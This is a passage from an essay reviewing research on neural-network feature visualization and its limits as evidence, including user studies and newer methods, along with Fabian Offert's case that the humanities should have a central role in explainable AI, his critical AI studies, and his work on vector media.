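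Ten people took part in the first experiment. In each trial they saw reference images for one channel of InceptionV1, some that activated it strongly and some that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Guessing would give 50 percent. Participants were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic reference images, made by the method of Olah and colleagues, and 92 percent of the time with ImageNet photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline. They were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs.

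In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72 percent of the time with synthetic images and 91 percent with photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople. Accuracy hardly differed between hand-picked and random channels, which answers the common objection that published visualizations are hand-picked. This doesn't help Offert and Bell much, because they chose their images for surprising content rather than readability.

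The experiments support Offert's advice to show several images rather than one. Participants were right about 65 percent of the time with a single synthetic image, and 72 percent of the time with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. The same change raised accuracy more with photographs, from 73 to 91 percent. On these numbers, somebody who wants to know what a channel responds to should look at many photographs first.

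Still, 82 percent is far above chance, so the regularized images contain information about how the network responds to photographs, even though Offert and Bell thought that making the images legible made them less representative. Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could by using photographs from the extremes of each channel's range, and scores might have been lower with less extreme ones. They also tested prediction, while Offert wanted to discover anomalies in a dataset. Nobody has compared regularized images with photographs for discovering anomalies in the cases he describes. A historian who went through the top-scoring fence photographs might have noticed the people too.

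### Do networks process visualizations like photographs?

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024, first posted in 2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues examined whether visualizations explain how a network processes images, which is different from predicting which photograph activates a neuron. They reasoned that if a visualization for "cat" explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same intermediate neurons as photographs of cats do.

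They checked this in InceptionV1, using visualizations of its output classes. At each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for two images, and scaled the result so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 meant as similar as two of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In the middle of the network, a cat visualization was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was. Similarity rose only in the last third.

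This weakens the fence image as evidence. Offert and Bell also visualized output neurons, in a later version of the same architecture, and their image may get its high score through different processing in the network than photographs of fences do. The rise in the last third means they may still share some features at the level of objects, so the image could still be useful as a hint. The result also fits Offert and Bell's recommendation to treat a visualization as an illustration and not as a trace.

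Geirhos and colleagues also proved that visualizations have a limit even if the search works perfectly. Suppose someone knows which image activates a neuron most, which activates it least, and how strong both activations are. For neural networks in general, this isn't enough to guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

The one-input functions *x* and *x*¹⁰ show why. For *x* between 0 and 1, both have their minimum of 0 at *x* = 0 and their maximum of 1 at *x* = 1, so their "visualizations" are identical. But at *x* = 0.8 the first gives 0.8 and the second about 0.11. The proof covers the worst case, so people can still predict well in practice, as they did in the earlier experiments. But that success must come from regularities in actual networks, which someone has to check each time.

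The researchers add that someone with access to a network can alter it to produce misleading visualizations, so visualizations are unsuitable for outside audits. They advise using visualizations to explore but not to confirm, and always together with examples from the dataset. Offert and Bell had worked in roughly this way when they went from the visualization to the training images, but not when they drew conclusions about what raises the classifier's score.

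### Newer methods

The experiments above tested the 2017 version of the technique, which researchers have since changed. One newer method, MACO, keeps the strength of each spatial frequency in the image at the level of a typical photograph and optimizes only how the frequencies are arranged. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of MACO with 174 participants, who saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and had to choose the one that activated a unit more. Their success depended significantly on which visualization method they had seen, and also on the network.

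In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) adjust the image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, instead of maximizing activation. A separate model, CLIP, recognized the intended class in 67 percent of their images for the ResNet50 network, compared with 13 percent for MACO and 7 percent for the method of Olah and colleagues. It recognized the class in 69 percent of real photographs. The 58 people in their user study also found the images easier to understand.

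However, this creates a new problem for someone who wants to criticize a dataset. Görgün and colleagues visualize a class using reference images chosen at random from that class. If a person appeared behind the fence, they might come from the reference photographs, whether or not the network responded to people.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) also supports Offert's advice about multiple images. It argues that maximally activating images show only a few instances of what a unit responds to. Its method searches for images that still activate the unit but differ as much as possible from a reference at some stage of the network. Depending on the stage, the images differ in brightness and contrast, in texture, or in pose.

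Optimized images also still differ from photographs. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the technique to a model that predicts brain responses. The optimized image activated the model's version of a face-selective brain region about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did. The paper cautions that this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

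Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) present a method in *DEXTER* that works without the training data and might have helped with open_nsfw. It searches for words that make an image generator produce pictures that strongly activate a chosen class. A language model then writes a report on the classifier's likely biases. They tested the method partly on Waterbirds, a dataset with a built-in link between bird species and background, so they could compare the results with a known bias. Nobody had such a reference for Yahoo's classifier. The method also adds more layers of interpretation than Offert was worried about in 2017, since both the generator and the language model have learned their own associations from other data. Carnemolla and colleagues say that activation maximization has made little progress in recent years, partly because people find the images hard to interpret.

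## Why Offert assigns explainable AI to the humanities

Offert thinks that explaining neural networks is largely a job for the humanities, although computer scientists ran nearly all the experiments on how far people can trust a feature visualization. He argued for a larger role for the humanities in 2023 than he had in 2020.

### From a joint task to a humanities question

In a 2020 article, Offert and Bell proposed "critical machine vision" as a joint task for computer science and image studies. Computer scientists who want to make a network interpretable have to decide what counts as an interpretation or a representation, and humanities scholars have long argued about both. In *Critical Machine Vision*, Bell and Offert (2020) presented the idea to a digital humanities conference as a plan to take established computer vision models apart with the methods of Bildwissenschaft. This German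 tradition of image studies examines scientific and other images as well as art.

In his 2023 German report, Offert calls the opacity of neural networks a humanities question in its own right, and specifically a question for image studies. Testing a network on new data measures how well it works, but doesn't explain why. He complains that people expect humanities scholars mainly to deal with the social and political failures of computer science, and overlook that opacity is already a subject for the humanities.

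Scholars can use explainable AI techniques to study a particular model, but Offert insists that they at the same time study the techniques themselves, as ways of making images. In the fence example, this means asking both what the network learned about fences and what the smoothing did to the picture. He also insists on working with specific models, because AI systems differ too much for general statements. Established techniques such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction, work well for simple models, but he says they fail even on fairly simple image systems.

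This is a good argument for involving image scholars, but it doesn't make the opacity of neural networks a humanities question. An art historian can study the history and conventions of X-ray images, but whether an X-ray shows a broken bone is still a medical question.

### The microscope comparison

Offert's main example is the Circuits project, which Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others ran at OpenAI. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues compare visualizations of networks to early microscopes, which revealed cells and made a new science possible, and ask what would emerge if researchers were willing to spend thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections.

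"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" claims that neural networks consist of understandable features, that the weights connect these features into circuits that carry out readable algorithms, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. It calls these claims speculative and notes that one of the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839 was badly wrong.

Offert describes this as an "empirical turn" and thinks it raises a basic question of image studies, namely what such techniques can reveal about how a system perceives the world beyond what comparing inputs with outputs can show. He repeats the objection that clearer images show less, and adds that people see patterns and faces where there are hardly any. He argues that feature visualizations depend on this habit because they are only just readable. In his account of the group's later history, he mistakenly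 describes Anthropic, which Olah co-founded, as a company devoted to the interpretability of image-processing systems, but it mainly develops language models.

The Circuits researchers give seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, and feature visualization is only one of them. The ImageNet photographs that strongly activate these neurons contain curves at the expected angle, and so do the artificial drawings that activate them. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started. The positive weights from an earlier curve detector are arranged along a curve, and later neurons use the results to detect circles and spirals. The researchers also set all the weights by hand and got detectors that behaved much like the originals. Even if Offert is right about legibility, that doesn't affect the other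 six arguments.

His suspicion is more useful against what Olah and colleagues write about visualization itself. They say it establishes a causal link because the procedure added everything in the image to make the neuron fire more. That isn't true when the procedure includes a smoothness penalty, which was the only reason two pixels were white in the four-pixel example. They also took the visualization of the cat-and-car neuron as evidence that it responded to separate things rather than a shared feature, but Cammarata's later work contradicted this. Offert was therefore right to worry about how people read these images, but it was engineers who discovered the mistake.

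The microscope comparison is also stronger than Offert allows. Lenses distort images and stains alter tissue, so biologists examine the same structure with different instruments and preparations. Similarly, the seven arguments about curves rely on different ways of examining a neuron.

Offert (2023) makes a better case for shared interests in a short review article, *Can We Read Neural Networks?*, which discusses two technical papers as historical documents, although both were less than ten years old. One is the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues on single neurons and combinations of neurons. The other, from 2014, is on training a network to predict the output of short computer programs. Offert thinks these papers mark the beginning of a kind of theoretical reflection within computer science that connects it with the humanities. If so, computer scientists came to these questions through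 their own work, which fits the joint task of 2020 better than the claim of 2023.

### AI Forensics

Offert wrote the 2023 report for AI Forensics, a project meant to put these ideas into practice. The research group KIM HfG Karlsruhe (2021) announced a three-year grant of 1.4 million euros for the project, but the Volkswagen Foundation's *AI Forensics* record lists 1,283,800 euros for July 2022 to December 2025. The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli led the project in Karlsruhe, with partners at Kassel, Cambridge, Durham and Santa Barbara.

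The partners planned an open-source toolkit that academics, civil organizations and public institutions could use to examine datasets, models and applications. They also planned four investigations, on face recognition, AI in humanitarian work, design methods that take account of bias, and visual models in the sciences. Offert described three steps for the work on images. The group would first collect all the image-based techniques of explainable AI, then work out how each one makes its images and what they show, and finally put selected techniques online as an interactive toolkit with a knowledge base.

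According to the program in AI Forensics' *Interpreting intelligent machines?* (2025), speakers at the project's Berlin symposium covered topics including machine translation, feminist approaches to explainable AI, the prediction of armed conflict and sparse autoencoders. The organizers announced two books, a workshop and an anthology for the remaining months. The toolkit was not on that list, though it may still have been built. It was the part of the plan that mattered most for Offert's argument, because it would let an art historian change the penalty on a visualization and see whether the people behind the fence disappear.

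### Against the single example

Offert next criticized other humanities scholars in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, a short polemic written with Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal of the University of Basel and first posted in 2024. Offert and Dhaliwal (2025) complain that these scholars often judge an AI system by one prompt and one bad answer. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a good answer next time. Critics also used to point to the extra fingers that image generators put on human hands, but developers later fixed that flaw.

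A probabilistic system needs a probabilistic critique, they argue. They point out that even Alan Turing's famous prediction of 1950 was statistical: after five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling the computer from a person. (They misread this as the computer winning 70 percent of the time. Turing's figure means at least 30.)

The number of examples a critic needs depends on the claim. If a chatbot reveals a stranger's phone number once, that shows it can, but finding out how often it does so takes many attempts.

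Offert and Dhaliwal also reject the idea that AI models are black boxes. Developers build each model on earlier architectures and often reuse parts of earlier models, so there is a lot to know about a model besides its inputs and outputs. They say explainable AI relies on the black-box story because it justifies the field's tools. Researchers therefore have to present a network as both impenetrable and worth studying for what the Circuits essay calls its "rich inner world".

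This may describe some marketing, and the two quote an IBM web page that fits it well. But a network can still be opaque even if someone has a motive for calling it that, and the two concede that there is no easy way to tell from a network's weights what it does. The Circuits group is also a poor example, because Olah and colleagues contrast their results with the picture of the network as a black box and write that they were surprised by how approachable it was.

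The visualizations of 2020 only partly meet the new standard. An image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same picture, so one objection to testing chatbots does not apply. But the optimization starts from random noise, and Offert and Bell used only one network and classes they had picked by hand. Suppose a share *p* of all starting points leads to a fence image with people in it. The chance that *n* images all show people is then *p*ⁿ. With one image, the observed result would have a 5 percent chance even if *p* were only 0.05. For 20 out of 20 images to show people with the same 5 percent chance, *p* would have to be about 0.86.

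Choosing the classes makes the problem worse. If chance alone produced something odd in 1 percent of visualizations, a person looking through all 1,000 ImageNet classes would find about ten oddities. Offert and Bell guarded against this by checking the training pictures of fences, which is much better than judging by a single example. They had no such safeguard when they reasoned from one picture to Google's search engine. Offert and Dhaliwal explicitly include themselves in their criticism, so it is fair to apply it here.

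Their own remedies still lack detail. They want more openness toward technical fields, a discussion of method, and a form of benchmarking based on close reading, so that the humanities don't just copy technical benchmarks. They give no worked example of a probabilistic close reading.

### From pictures of neurons to vector space

Offert had meanwhile turned to models that process text and images together. In *There Is a Digital Art History*, Impett and Offert (2023) start from a question Johanna Drucker had asked ten years earlier about whether computers had changed how art historians understand images or only made the images easier to access. They think object recognition mostly made images easier to access. A classifier confuses birds with airplanes because people photograph both against the sky, and it captures nothing else about how they are related.

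Impett and Offert also tell a cautionary story about their own field. In 2012 the art historian Horst Bredekamp said it was impossible for machines to read images, because they have no bodies. He cited specialists who doubted that a computer would recognize Van Gogh's painted chair as a chair even in a thousand years. Impett and Offert show Google's image recognition service identifying the chair.

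CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, learns from pictures paired with captions and places both in one vector space. Suppose this space had only two dimensions, with a photograph of a chair at (3, 4), the phrase "a wooden chair" at (4, 3) and the phrase "tax return" at (4, −3). To compare two of these vectors, a program multiplies the matching coordinates, adds the products and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. Each vector here has length 5, so the photograph and "a wooden chair" score (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, while the photograph and "tax return" score (12 − 12)/25 = 0. CLIP compares pictures with sentences in the same way, but in hundreds of dimensions.

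An art historian can use such a model to search a collection for something as vague as "violence" or "70s neighborhood". The results depend on both the collection and the associations the model learned for those words from its training pictures. Impett and Offert conclude that nobody can analyze images with such a model without also criticizing the model. This is the strongest version of Offert's case because it gives humanities scholars a specific advantage. Someone who already knows the collection well can notice when the model's associations with "70s neighborhood" don't fit it.

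Offert moved further from pictures of neurons when he wrote about image generators. In *A sign that spells*, he and Phan describe DALL·E as compressing meaning, a process they call "invisual" even though its results are pictures. They also argue that the model kept reproducing whiteness as a default despite OpenAI's attempts to correct this.

### Neural exchange value

Impett and Offert's *Vector Media* (2026) extends the argument to all media. According to the publisher's description, neural networks convert every medium into vectors in a shared space, where anything can be compared with anything else. "Neural exchange value" is the value a cultural artifact gains from its capacity to function as a vector, rather than from its meaning or context. In the made-up example, the photograph of the chair counts only as (3, 4), so who took it and why matters only if it changes those numbers.

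In an abstract for *Vector Media*, a January 2026 University of Amsterdam talk, Offert places the bias of such systems in "the logic of representation itself". He argues that their ideologies are often not directly visible in the outputs or even in the training data. Perceptual bias concerned only vision systems, but Offert now applies the idea to text and every other medium. This makes the claim harder to check. A bias that never affected any output would hardly matter, so critics still need to show which search results or generated pictures it changes.

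The term alludes to Karl Marx for a historical reason. David Berry, a digital humanities scholar at the University of Sussex, recounts that Impett and Offert found the link in Geoffrey Hinton's 1977 doctoral thesis on computer vision. Hinton, later a pioneer of deep learning, needed a way to compare competing hypotheses about what a scene contains. Marx had argued that goods must share some common essence if people can exchange them at a price. Hinton reasoned that hypotheses must also have something in common to be comparable, and chose probability.

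In *Real Abstraction Without Exchange*, Berry (2026) concludes that the exchange form is built into the design of today's models. A remark in one thesis is too little evidence for that conclusion. Hinton's common measure was probability, while an embedding model compares positions in a space. Researchers in information retrieval were also comparing documents as vectors before 1977. The analogy with money is limited too. A coat and a length of linen with the same price are interchangeable in the market because price reduces each to one number. A vector keeps hundreds of numbers, so two objects can be close in some respects and far apart in others.

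The book's second chapter, "Machine Bildwissenschaft", shares its title with a conference that Impett organized in May 2025. The announcement, AI Forensics' *Machine Bildwissenschaft* (2025), describes the conference's subject as how AI systems shape histories of seeing and are shaped by them. In the abstract of his conference talk, Offert argues that networks contain historical models of vision, perception and meaning. He had studied the pictures engineers made of a network in 2020, but here he applies image studies to the network itself, treating it as a theory of images with a history.

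The same abstract announces "a media theory of the black box", a term Offert and Dhaliwal had just attacked. *They are locking the black boxes* (Impett 2025) also describes current systems as increasingly closed black boxes. The two uses are compatible if the term refers to secrecy. A company that keeps its weights and training data secret creates a black box, because studying the history of the architecture cannot reveal them.

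### What the humanities add to experiments

M. Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher of computation, goes further than Offert. In *Beyond Human* (2020) she argues that deep learning abstracts in ways that have no common measure with human thought, so explaining a network takes more than translating its operations into our terms. If she is right, explainable AI is of little use for studying models, though scholars could still study the images it produces.

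The Circuits work is some evidence against the strong version of this view. Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These neurons seem to help the network find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. No one had thought of this feature in advance, but it can be explained in one sentence. Fazi could reply that the sentence is a human substitute for what the network does. But the hand-made curve detectors suggest that people can sometimes use such descriptions to build working parts, which makes that reply less convincing.

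The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, by contrast, want interpretability research to be more rigorous. In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), they complain that researchers rely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", which is almost the title of Offert's paper from the same year. They propose three kinds of test: experts doing a real task with the explanation, ordinary people doing a simplified task, and formal measures that need no people. The experiments by Borowski and colleagues are of the second kind. A test of the first kind would suit Offert well. Researchers could plant a known bias in a collection of paintings and see whether art historians find it sooner with visualizations than without.

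The Circuits researchers want yet another standard. A passage quoted in *Distill*, an item in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, contrasts the two common proposals for evaluating interpretability, benchmarks and user studies. The newsletter describes the group's aim as making the field a natural science, like biology. Neither approach leaves the humanities responsible for finding out what a network does, and Offert's work doesn't give them a better method for doing so.

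People don't decide by experiment what is worth explaining, or to whom. An explanation that satisfies a company's lawyers, for example, may be useless to the person whose loan the company refused. Berry has argued that the demand for explanations of automated decisions, which grew with European data protection law, gives digital humanities scholars a way to criticize the tools they use.

His work on vectors has a good example of a question an engineer might not think to ask. Berry (2026), in *What is Vector Space?*, worries that models blur together contested concepts such as "solidarity" and "compliance", which appear in similar contexts but imply very different relationships to power. He expects the blurring to favor the dominant usage, since institutions produce so many documents about compliance.

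Berry's technical explanation is weaker. He partly blames bfloat16, a number format with only two or three decimal digits of precision. But this format has 128 steps between 1 and 2, and a model may use 4,096 dimensions, so rounding alone is unlikely to put two words in the same place. Berry names the training data and the training objective as the main causes. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by running the same model at different levels of precision and measuring how often it confuses the two words in sentences where the difference matters. Someone who knows the history of labor politics would need to choose those sentences.
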